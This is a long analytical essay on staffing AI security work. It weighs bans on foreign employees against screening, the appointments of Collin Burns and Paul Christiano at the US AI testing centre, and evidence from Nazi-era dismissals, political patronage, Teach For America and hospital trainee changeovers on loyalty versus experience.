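Supporters of exclusion have some good arguments. A foreign government can threaten an employee's parents if they still live in that country. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A thief with a foreign passport also has a country to flee to, as Linwei Ding did when he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. After the FBI arrested the Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026, the investor Shaun Maguire and Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, again urged technology companies to focus on hiring US citizens. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), which quotes The Washington Post, adds that a Pentagon official had complained in court papers that March about Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China.

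The OpenAI case is weaker evidence for a ban than it looks. The Department of Justice charged Abdulrahman Alfozan with trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage, and the government hasn't said whether he was working for anyone. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). He had lived in the United States for more than a decade and had a green card (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*), so the deemed-export rule would not have covered him. Only a stricter, citizens-only hiring policy would have kept him out.

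The main argument against a ban is that a person's contacts and conduct are better evidence of risk than citizenship. Even the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, seems to accept this in hard cases. When someone's status is unclear, it looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*. Alfozan had such ties. He worked part-time for a venture capital fund that invests in Middle Eastern technology, and he said on a podcast that he and other Saudi engineers advised organisations in Saudi Arabia. Many harmless people do the same, so these ties would have justified questioning him but not rejecting him.

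Some invented numbers show what each policy gives up. A company has 1,000 American and 1,000 foreign staff. One in 10,000 of the Americans is a spy, and one in 1,000 of the foreigners. A review of contacts flags 100 of the foreign staff and catches 70% of the spies among them:

| Policy | People excluded | Spies expected among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | 0 | 1.1 |
| Exclude foreign staff whom the review flags | 100 | 0.4 |
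| Exclude all foreign staff | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The ban is safer than judging people by their contacts, but it excludes 900 more people to lower the expected number of spies by 0.3, or 3,000 more people for each additional spy kept out. That might be justified for a handful of posts with access to model weights, but it would be badly out of proportion for a whole company, especially if investigators could clear most of the 100 people flagged because of their contacts.

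The result depends heavily on guesses. Nobody has published the true share of spies among foreign or American AI staff, or shown how many a contacts review would catch. The table also assumes that intelligence services don't adapt. If a company hired only citizens, a foreign service would try harder to recruit citizens, and it might succeed. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who both passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, were Americans born in New York.

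### Scientists who left during the China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and theft of research for China. It prosecuted spies and hackers, but also academics accused of hiding Chinese funding or positions on official forms. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some cases were still open and some defendants were out of reach abroad. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor, and the department ended the campaign a month later.

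Many more scientists were frightened than were charged. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at US universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). About 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those who had won federal grants wanted to avoid applying for them. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower.

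Xie and colleagues also tracked departures through the addresses on scientists' papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and it rose faster after 2018. The Justice Department caused only part of this increase. Chinese universities were also offering better jobs, the number of Chinese scientists in America had grown, and the pandemic disrupted many lives.

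*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) handles that problem better because it compares ethnically Chinese researchers with others over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to take a PhD in the United States, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose other English-speaking countries. Rising hostility also seems to have cut the output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in America by 2% to 6%. These estimates measure the effect of political tension in general, including tighter visa rules, and can't isolate the effect of the prosecutions.

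An AI company that dismisses one Chinese engineer on thin evidence could also lose other Chinese engineers, who may fear the same treatment and can get jobs elsewhere. After the arrest at OpenAI, employees discussed on the company's messaging system whether the government would now press OpenAI to stop hiring foreigners.

### Qian Xuesen goes to China

Qian Xuesen came to America from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the Air Force, and went to Germany in 1945 to question Wernher von Braun, who had designed the V-2 missile. In 1949 he applied for US citizenship.

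In June 1950 the Army withdrew Qian Xuesen's security clearance because the FBI believed that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. His biographer Iris Chang, in *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995), found no good evidence that he had been a member or a spy. He could no longer do much of his work, so he decided to go back to China. Officials then stopped him from leaving, held him for two weeks and kept him under surveillance for five years. By then, much of what he knew was out of date. In 1955 the government let him go after talks with China over American prisoners.

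Qian went on to lead China's missile programme, which launched its first missile in 1960 and tested one with a nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a former senior Navy official, called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet design, and Soviet engineers had helped, so China would probably have built missiles without Qian, though more slowly.

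The American government withdrew Qian's security clearance and later deported him, and the deportation did most of the damage. It could have helped him stay as a university professor without access to secrets. The wartime Army had handled suspects at Berkeley more carefully, by moving those it could to harmless posts where it could still reach them. An AI company that no longer trusts an engineer with the model weights can likewise offer other work, at least if it has no evidence of theft.

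### Collin Burns and the US testing centre

Governments may also exclude people for where they used to work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, but he lost the post within days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and had done well-known research on how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

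According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, The Washington Post reported that Burns was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. The two accounts are compatible, because the official did not give a reason for the decision.

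At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Press reports mentioned no objection to Burns's earlier job at OpenAI, so if the Post is right, the problem was probably the dispute with Anthropic rather than a general worry about ties to industry.

The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, although that isn't in the department's April announcement as Mitchell quotes it. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within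 weeks.

It had still not done so by 8 November, when the Associated Press looked at the centre again in a report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) had written to the White House to ask about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics shape the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring more money and attention.

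Burns's removal didn't cause all of this, and he might have struggled with the same budget and White House. But it probably discouraged others from joining the centre. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so people who know how to test them have often worked at one. A researcher at Anthropic, or at any company that might fall out with the government next year, now has reason to doubt whether a job at the centre would last a week.

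### Paul Christiano and the threatened resignations

Two years earlier, under President Biden, the objection was to a candidate's beliefs. The government planned to appoint Paul Christiano to the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano was the alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky had named as someone a project might have to trust. In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the plan. They reportedly feared that his ties to effective altruism, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future matters a great deal morally, would compromise the institute's objectivity.

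The report relies on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It doesn't make clear whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. One source also made a separate complaint that managers had rushed the hiring. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension, but that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the institute's tasks, such as work on chemical and biological risks.

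The government still named Christiano head of AI safety on 16 April, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. No wave of resignations seems to have followed. The threats may have been exaggerated, or the scientists may have changed their minds after meeting him.

In both cases people assumed that an association would distort a candidate's judgement, without publicly citing an example of it doing so. But the NIST staff, if the report is accurate, at least raised a worry about how the institute would do its work. A tester who cares mainly about distant catastrophes might well neglect more ordinary harms, such as biased decisions about loans.

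### When an affiliation is a conflict of interest

Federal ethics rules offer a reasonable test. It is a crime for officials to take part in a decision that affects their own financial interests. They should normally also stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. The same regulation makes clear that it gives no reason to exclude people for their political, religious or moral views. Applied to the head of a centre that tests AI models, that works out roughly as follows:

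| Tie | Is it a conflict? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in a company whose models the centre tests | Yes | Sell the shares |
| Left that company three months ago | Yes, for that company's models | Let a colleague decide on them for a year |
| Left three years ago and kept no shares | Usually not | Disclose it |
| Believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | No | Publish the test methods and have a second person check the results |

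The remedies let the government keep the expert. Christiano, for instance, stepped down as a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board when he joined the institute. There was also a reasonable argument against appointing Burns: only a few companies build the strongest models, so a director who had to stay out of every decision about Anthropic would miss a large part of the job. But that argument applies equally to someone who had just left OpenAI or Google, and the department could have considered it before offering Burns the post.

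Strong beliefs can bias a tester even when no money is involved, but whether that is bad depends on the job. In Prendergast's model, a sceptical official sometimes does more accurate work than a neutral one because scepticism gives the official a reason to look harder. Excluding everyone with strong views on AI risk would also leave the centre with people who have not thought much about it or who keep their views to themselves.

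### What German universities lost after 1933

None of these American cases shows how much an organisation loses when it removes capable people for reasons unrelated to their work. Employers that do this usually differ from others in many ways, so a simple comparison can mislead. The best evidence comes from Nazi Germany, where the government forced the same policy on all employers at once.

A German law of 7 April 1933 removed Jewish and politically suspect people from the civil service, which included university professors. The universities lost about 15% of their physicists and chemists and a slightly larger share of their mathematicians. Those dismissed were unusually good, and in physics their work had received more than half of the citations. Göttingen, perhaps the best place in the world to study mathematics, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some universities lost none.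 The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many scientists with departments that lost few, before and after 1933.

Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Bombed departments later recovered, but the effect of losing scientists was still there in 1980. Departments that lost a star scientist did much worse, because stars attract other good people. AI research relies far more on computing power than physics did in the 1930s, so losing people may not do four times as much harm as losing equipment, but it would be surprising if it did little harm.

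Students suffered as well. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) followed doctoral students in mathematics. When the quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points less likely to ever become full professors.

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found that the scientists who stayed published about as much as before, even when they had lost excellent colleagues in their own department. The departments declined because they had lost those people and replaced them with weaker scientists. If the same holds for an AI company, its remaining engineers could keep working normally after a purge, and managers might not notice a problem until the next few rounds of hiring.

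### Companies that expelled Jewish managers

German companies drove out their Jewish managers under pressure from the Nazi party and its supporters. *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) uses the names of people in about 30,000 senior posts at 655 companies listed on the Berlin stock exchange. Jewish managers held about 15% of those posts in 1932 and almost none by 1938.

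The study compares companies that had employed many Jewish managers with those that had employed few. On average, the affected companies lost about a fifth of their senior managers. Their share prices fell by roughly 10% relative to the others and stayed lower for at least ten years. Dividends and returns on assets fell too. In total, the expulsions wiped out market value equal to about 1.8% of Germany's national income. Companies suffered most when they lost managers with university degrees or connections to other businesses.

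*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) found that patents by US inventors rose by 31% in the fields of chemists who had fled Germany for America, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Much of the increase came from Americans who were new to those fields. An AI project that excludes a skilled engineer may therefore lose the engineer's work and also help a competitor train others.

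### Why a milder screen may cost less

An ordinary security screen would probably do less damage than the Nazi dismissals did. The dismissals removed about one scientist in seven within a few years, including many of the best. A screen for foreign contacts might exclude one applicant in fifty, with skills closer to average. If the damage is proportional, excluding 2% of scientists would lower output by about 0.04 standard deviations, which few managers would notice. An AI company can also hire replacements from all over the world, whereas German universities were cut off from many of the people who could have filled the vacant professorships.

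The dismissals also brought no security benefit to offset the loss, because the professors were no threat to their departments. By contrast, a well-designed screen for access to model weights keeps out some people who would have stolen the weights, and preventing one theft could be worth more than keeping several good engineers.

The German figures may be too low in other respects. Waldinger compared departments, so his estimates miss any harm that every department suffered, such as the loss of foreign visitors. AI knowledge is also concentrated in very few people. If three engineers understand a company's training code, a rule that removes one of them takes away a third of that knowledge, even if it excludes few people across the company.

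## Do committed but less experienced staff perform worse? The measured evidence

An employer who prefers a trusted novice to an able specialist needs to know how many more mistakes the novice will make. In the earlier example, the novice had a 6% chance of a serious error in a year and the specialist 2%, but those numbers were invented. No well-known study compares AI teams hired for commitment with AI teams hired for experience, and AI companies don't publish the staff error records such a study would need. The closest measurements come from government offices, schools and hospitals.

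The relevant differences between people are in alignment, ability and experience. In this literature, alignment means sharing the organisation's aims and is unrelated to the alignment of AI models. Experience means time spent doing the work. An ideal study would vary one of the three and hold the other two constant. Most studies vary at least two, because a loyal appointee is usually also a newcomer.

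### Political appointees and career managers

American presidents choose political appointees, partly for loyalty, to run some government bureaux, while career civil servants run others. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis, 2007) compared the two groups using grades from the White House budget office. The office gave each of 614 federal programmes a score out of 100, based on 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its purpose, planning, management and results. After adjusting for differences in the programmes' type, size and political origins, Lewis found that those under appointees scored five or six points lower, enough to move a weak programme from the 10th percentile to the 5th.

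Inexperience could explain most of this gap. About 71% of the career managers had worked in their bureau before running it, compared with 25% of the Senate-confirmed appointees. The career managers had also been in charge longer, for an average of 38 months compared with 20. Lewis estimated that earlier work in the bureau added roughly five points, and ten more months in charge added about two. By rough arithmetic, these two differences account for four or five of the six points. A loyal appointee who already knew the bureau should therefore have done nearly as well as a career manager, and Lewis suggested that presidents look for such people.

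Only experience in the same bureau seemed to help. Managers who had run a business, worked in another department or earned an advanced degree did no better overall. A specialist hired from outside an AI company might therefore take some time to outperform a committed junior who already knows its systems. But computer security skills probably transfer better than management skills, since many companies use similar servers and face similar attacks.

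Closeness to the president's circle did help with programme design. Managers who had worked in the White House or Congress scored 13 or 14 points higher on whether a programme had a clear purpose and a sound design, but they were no better at running it.

Nobody assigned managers to programmes at random, so appointees may have had harder jobs. The average programme under a Senate-confirmed appointee had a budget five times as large as one under a career manager. Lewis controlled for budgets and tested for other differences, but such tests can't rule them all out. He also could no longer detect the gap when he used the budget office's broad verdicts, such as "effective" and "ineffective", with all his controls. Any bias among the White House graders, however, would presumably have favoured the president's appointees.

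### Managers from the campaign

In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (2012), Gallo and Lewis extended this work to 1,016 programmes and looked separately at appointees who had worked for the president's campaign or party. These appointees were presumably among the most loyal. Their programmes scored 9 to 13 points below those of other appointees, whose programmes scored 5 to 7 points below those of career managers.

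These differences are large, but the campaign and party group contained only 16 people. When Gallo and Lewis compared managers within the same department, the gap between this group and other appointees shrank to four to six points and was no longer clearly different from zero. The grades are also open to question, because only about 18% of the career executives who had taken part in the grading thought the scores generally or almost always reflected real differences.

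Gallo and Lewis's larger study also contradicts the earlier explanation, because it found no benefit from having worked in the bureau before. An extra year in charge added only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Campaign staff had served about a year and a half less than career managers, which explains roughly one point of the gap. If the rest of the gap is real, it must come from something else, such as lower ability or more interest in politics than in management. So the American figures give some reason to expect worse results from people chosen for loyalty, but they don't show whether more experience would close the gap.

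### Jobs for supporters in Brazil

Mayors in Brazil can fill many public jobs without a formal examination. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) uses data on about two million people who had run for local councils or donated to campaigns. It focuses on elections that a mayor won by less than five percentage points. Luck plays a large part in such close races, so the winner's supporters should otherwise resemble the loser's.

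Backing the winner raised a person's chance of holding a public job from 22.5% to 33%, and less able supporters gained more. For jobs that called for a university degree, the chance rose by 6.9 percentage points for the winner's supporters without a degree and by 5.4 points for those with one. Supporters who had earned little in private companies also gained more than those who had earned a lot.

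This is weaker evidence against hiring on loyalty than it appears, because the mayors seem mostly to have been rewarding past support. People who had recently switched parties gained about as much as long-standing members, which would be odd if mayors were looking for shared beliefs. Colonnelli and colleagues also did not measure how well anyone did the job.

Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, also compared close elections but came closer to measuring performance. When a new party took over a town, it replaced many public employees, including staff in town-run schools. Pupils' test scores in those schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. In the same towns, schools outside the mayor's control showed no such fall.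 Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results.

The lower scores may have had little to do with the new employees' loyalty, because replacing many people at once disrupts a school whoever the replacements are. Toral (2024) adds in *Turnover* that governments that lose an election also reshuffle staff before they leave, so some of the disruption starts before any newcomer arrives. For an AI company, the results from Brazilian schools are better evidence against mass replacement than against adding one committed novice to an experienced team.

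### Governors with a friend in London

Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, compared the same governors under different ministers. Until 1930 the British minister for the colonies could appoint governors at will. Ministers lasted about three years on average and governors served six-year terms, so a governor might work under a minister from his old school one year and a stranger the next. Xu (2017), in a working paper of the same title, describes the study's records, which cover 456 governors in 70 colonies.

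The same governor in the same colony raised 4% less revenue in years when the minister was a relative, a fellow aristocrat or someone who had attended the same school or university, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*. Governors with these connections gave more tax exemptions to wealthy settlers, and their colonies invested less. The difference disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

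When a cabinet reshuffle brought a governor's friend to power, the governor's ability and training didn't change, but the governor probably had less to fear from doing a poor job. School and family ties aren't the same as belief in a mission, and a colony's tax revenue is a narrow measure of good government. But a manager at an AI company who recruits a trusted friend and then judges that friend's work could create the same problem, even if both of them care about safety. Having someone else decide on the friend's promotion would be a simple precaution.

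### When the president changes and the staff stay

The cleanest evidence on political alignment in these studies comes from US officials who buy services and building work for the government. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) identified more than 15,000 of these officials by matching federal personnel records with voter registrations. A change of president brings some officials into political agreement with their leaders and puts others at odds with them, without changing anyone's ability. Spenkuch and colleagues could therefore compare each official's contracts under a president of their own party with those under a president of the other party, while allowing for years of service.

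The data covered about 1.08 million contracts, which on average cost 18.6% more than the original price. When an official's party was out of power, the overrun was higher by about 1% of the contract's value. The difference was largest where officials had the most discretion. It was about $1,800 per $100,000 on contracts above $25,000, and too small to distinguish from zero on smaller ones. Long contracts also finished later when the official's party was out of power. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

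The officials' workloads and types of contract stayed the same, so they weren't getting worse assignments. In surveys, civil servants said they worked harder and identified more with their agency's mission when their own party held the White House. Spenkuch and colleagues therefore think morale is the most likely cause.

Party registration is a crude measure of belief in an agency's work, and the personnel data leave out Defense Department staff, who handle some of the most sensitive purchases. Still, the result gives some support to employers who want committed staff. It also suggests that an AI company can lose the benefit of commitment without replacing anyone, because committed staff who dislike a change of direction may put in less effort as well as resist it.

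Competence matters in the same line of work. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2019), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, also studied federal contracts for services and building work, but compared bureaux whose competence had changed for a reason close to chance, the deaths of certain employees. More competent bureaux had shorter delays, smaller overruns and fewer renegotiations. The method isn't perfect, because a death can disrupt an office in other ways too. The two studies also measure alignment and competence on different scales, so they can't show how much competence an employer should give up for a more committed official.

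### Committed beginners in the classroom

Teach For America (TFA) recruits promising graduates, gives them a few weeks of summer training and sends them to teach for two years in schools in poor American communities. Its recruits are committed and able but new to teaching. Researchers have tested them in randomised trials, using a lottery within each school to assign pupils to a TFA teacher or to another teacher of the same grade or course.

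In 2004, Paul Decker, Daniel Mayer and Steven Glazerman published the first national trial of Teach For America (TFA) teachers, which covered nearly 2,000 pupils in 17 primary schools. The TFA teachers' pupils scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in maths than other teachers' pupils, equivalent to about an extra month of teaching, and the same in reading. In 2013, Melissa Clark and colleagues reported a trial in secondary maths, where the TFA teachers had taught for about two years on average and the others for about ten. The TFA teachers' pupils scored 0.07 standard deviations higher. Clark and another team then studied 36 primary schools and reported in 2015 that the two groups' pupils did equally well overall, although the TFA teachers averaged less than two years of experience and the others more than 13.

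In these schools, the committed beginners did no worse than the veterans and sometimes did better. This is consistent with studies of hiring, which find a very weak correlation between years of experience and performance. But TFA rejects most of its applicants, and many of those it accepts have excellent academic records. Their ability may have made up for their lack of experience, and their commitment may have added little. The trials are therefore much better evidence about brilliant, dedicated newcomers than about people an AI company hires mainly because they can be trusted.

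Mistakes in teaching are also easier to fix. A teacher can go back over a confusing fractions lesson the next day, but an engineer who exposes model weights for an afternoon may never be able to undo the mistake. And many TFA teachers leave after their two years, so a school that relies on them has to keep training beginners.

### Does recruiting for talent lose public spirit?

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) examines the choice from the employer's side. Zambia was recruiting health workers for a new post serving rural communities. The recruitment posters stressed career prospects in some districts, chosen at random, and service to the community in the others.

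The career posters drew applicants who, on average, cared less about helping others, as an employer who screens for commitment would fear. But the difference came from the less talented applicants. Among the most talented, who got the jobs, those drawn by the career posters cared just as much about helping others as the rest.

They also did the work better. According to an earlier version of the study, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2016), they made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight children fell by five percentage points, which Ashraf and colleagues describe in the published article as a 25% decrease in child malnutrition. All the recruits did the same job on the same terms, so the improvement came from who applied and was chosen, not from a promise that made some work harder.

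When hiring for an AI project, the trade-off between skill and commitment can look worse among all applicants than among the few worth hiring. Suppose 100 people answer an advertisement that stresses pay and career, and 60 of them care only about the money. If six of the ten best engineers among the 100 also care about safety, the employer can still fill five posts with committed people. An advertisement that stressed only the mission might have attracted fewer of those ten.

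The Zambian result comes from one experiment with one kind of job, and nobody offered the health workers a large bribe to harm their patients. A recruit who visits more households because good work leads to promotion may be an excellent health worker but a poor choice to guard model weights, because a foreign state might pay them far more than any promotion would.

### When the new doctors arrive

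The best-known evidence on the effect of inexperience alone comes from trainee doctors. Each summer, teaching hospitals replace many of their junior doctors at once. This year's graduates are probably about as able and committed as last year's, but they have a year less practice. If inexperience is dangerous, more patients should die just after the changeover.

In England, new doctors start on the first Wednesday in August. Min Hua Jen and colleagues at Imperial College London compared emergency patients admitted on that day with those admitted on the last Wednesday in July, using data on nearly 300,000 patients over nine years. In a 2009 article, they reported that the odds of dying within a week were 6% higher for the August patients. About 1.5% of patients died, so this amounts to roughly one extra death for every 1,100 admitted. The result was only just statistically significant.

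American medical trainees start in July. David Phillips and Gwendolyn Barker examined death certificates from 1979 to 2006 and reported in 2010 that fatal medication errors in hospitals and similar places rose by 10% that month in counties with teaching hospitals, but not in other counties. A year later, John Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies of the yearly changeover of trainees and concluded that deaths increase, because the larger and better-designed studies tended to find an effect.

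Later research has mostly not confirmed this. Cheryl Zogg and colleagues reviewed 113 studies from three decades and found that about nine in ten showed no harm from the changeover. In the pooled results, patients admitted at the start of the training year were no more likely to die or suffer major complications than those admitted at the end. Some of the early findings may have been due to chance, and hospitals may also have become better at looking after their beginners.

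Even a true effect of 6% would be hard to apply to one person. If a novice's chance of a serious error were only 6% higher than the specialist's, it would be 2.12% instead of 2%, and the novice in the earlier example would be the safer hire whenever a breach did more than 0.15 times the damage of a mistake. That would be far too generous to novices, because the figures describe whole hospitals, where senior doctors and nurses stay in place and make many of the decisions, which reduces the newcomers' effect on the results. The figures also include the disruption caused by many trainees changing posts on the same day, which is unrelated to their medical knowledge.

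### How supervision can hide inexperience

A beginner's mistake harms a patient only if nobody catches it. Suppose new doctors make ten dangerous prescribing errors per 1,000 prescriptions and doctors with a year's practice make five. If pharmacists and senior colleagues catch 90% of each group's errors, the new doctors cause one harmful error per 1,000 prescriptions and the more experienced doctors cause 0.5. If seniors watch more closely in August, so that 95% of the new doctors' errors are caught, both groups cause 0.5. A researcher who counts harmed patients will then see no difference, although the new doctors still make twice as many mistakes.

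This would explain why a real gap in skill can have so little effect on death rates. It would also explain what Anupam Jena and colleagues found in 2013 among American heart attack patients. In hospitals with many trainees, 22.7% of the patients at highest risk died in July, against 18.8% in May. Lower-risk patients did equally well in both months, and so did both groups in hospitals with few trainees. A senior doctor has time to correct a mistake with a stable patient, but perhaps not with one who is close to death. Still, researchers who split patients into enough groups will sometimes find a difference by chance.

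A little direct evidence suggests that preparation helps. Hospitals in Bristol had new doctors spend several days shadowing the people they were about to replace, and reported about half as many mistakes in the first four months. This was a before-and-after comparison in one place, so other changes could have contributed. In 2012 the National Health Service made at least four days of shadowing compulsory for new doctors in England.

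An AI company can copy some of this by making a new engineer's changes to server permissions wait until an experienced colleague approves them. As in hospitals, though, the experienced colleague then spends hours on checking instead of other work. The company also has to find that person in the first place, because a team made up entirely of trusted beginners would have nobody to catch the mistakes.

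### What each study changed

Sorted by what differed between the people compared, the results look less contradictory:

| Setting | Alignment | Ability | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contract officials under a president of the other party | Lower | Same | Same | Overruns higher by about 1% of contract value |
| Bureaux with more competent staff | Not measured | Higher | Not separated from ability | Smaller overruns and delays |
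| Zambian health workers drawn by a career | Same among those hired | Higher | All new to the post | 29% more household visits |
| Hospitals after trainees change over | Same | Same | Lower | From no detectable harm to 6% higher odds of death |
| TFA teachers | Probably higher | Probably higher | Much lower | The same, or up to 0.15 standard deviations better |
| US political appointees | Probably higher | Unclear | Lower in the bureau | Five or six points lower out of 100 |
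| US campaign and party staff | Probably highest | Perhaps lower | Lower | A further 4 to 13 points lower |
| Brazilian schools after a change of party | Perhaps higher | Perhaps lower | Lower, with heavy turnover | Test scores 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower |

The table omits the British governors because their aims, ability and experience stayed the same and only their protection changed. It also omits the Brazilian party supporters because nobody measured their work.

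When only alignment varied, greater alignment improved performance slightly. Higher ability improved performance in both studies that examined it. Less experience alone did little measurable harm, at least in hospitals where senior staff check the work. The clearly bad results come from cases where loyal people with less experience, and perhaps less ability, were in charge. Being in charge may matter a great deal, because a trainee doctor has a supervisor, while the head of a bureau has subordinates who may hesitate to point out a mistake.

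On this evidence, a committed novice is a reasonable choice for a junior post under an expert, provided the novice is also talented, but a much worse choice to run the security team.

### Which of these jobs resemble work on AI?

Unlike most of these jobs, sensitive AI work is hard to check, people may wait years to learn whether they did it well, and its worst outcomes are very rare.

The contract evidence is the best match for work that is hard to check. Alignment mattered most on large and unusual contracts, where officials had the kind of discretion a safety tester has when choosing whether to run ten more experiments or stop and write the report. Alignment might therefore matter more for the tester than the average effect of 1% suggests, though it might hardly matter for an engineer who follows a fixed checklist.

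The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that long practice produces reliable judgement only where the work follows regular patterns and people soon find out whether they were right. A network defender who faces ordinary attacks every week can learn a lot in ten years. Someone who judges whether a new kind of model could escape human control gets almost no such feedback, so ten years in the job may be worth little more than two. An employer should therefore pay more for experience when hiring someone to guard model weights than when hiring someone to forecast dangers that nobody has yet seen.

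Rare disasters are the hardest to study. Hospitals can study deaths because thousands of patients die every year. But if specialists caused a catastrophe in 0.1% of working years and novices in 0.2%, a study would need about 23,500 years of work from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and no AI company will ever have that much data. None of the studies measured betrayal either, so they help estimate e, the chance of a serious mistake, but not p, the chance of a breach.

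AI companies could still measure smaller mistakes, which are much more common. If 2% of specialists and 6% of novices made a serious but recoverable error each year, a study with about 375 people in each group could detect the difference within a year. A large company could get a result sooner by counting every faulty change that reviewers send back. It could also plant harmless mistakes in server settings and see who notices them. The company would have to allow for novices getting easier tasks and closer review, but it would learn more about its own engineers from even a rough count than from another study of Brazilian schools.

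## Teams chosen for loyalty or shared beliefs: occupied Iraq, FTX and DOGE

Statistical studies find that American political appointees run programmes slightly worse than career managers, but the studies don't show how a particular appointment leads to a particular mistake. Three well-known cases give more detail. In occupied Iraq, at the crypto exchange FTX and in the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), leaders gave great power to people they trusted partly for their loyalty or beliefs. All three went badly wrong, though it is harder to say how much the choice of staff was to blame.

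### Political questions for jobs in Baghdad

After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) governed Iraq for just over a year. The Pentagon office of Jim O'Beirne, a political appointee, screened many of the civilians who wanted to work there. The Seattle Times' *GOP loyalty dictated who would rebuild Iraq* (2006), adapted from a book by the journalist Rajiv Chandrasekaran, reports that O'Beirne's staff asked applicants whether they had voted for George W. Bush. Two people said the staff also asked about abortion. O'Beirne looked for candidates through Republican congressmen and conservative think tanks, and he discarded applications from people whose views he found suspect, even if they spoke Arabic. He did not respond to requests for comment.

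This route supplied only a small part of the CPA's staff. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Hiring Practices Used To Staff the Iraqi Provisional Authorities* (2009) counted 2,291 people who worked for the CPA or its predecessor, of whom 366 (16%) were newly hired civilians. The rest were soldiers, contractors or civil servants on loan. But about 63 of the 366 got senior jobs, so the new hires had influence out of proportion to their number.

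The Inspector General compared the résumés of 263 new hires with their job requirements and rated 138 (53%) as qualified. It rated the other 125 as "partially qualified", which could mean that they partly met a single requirement. The test was lenient, because officials generally wrote the job description after receiving the chosen person's résumé.

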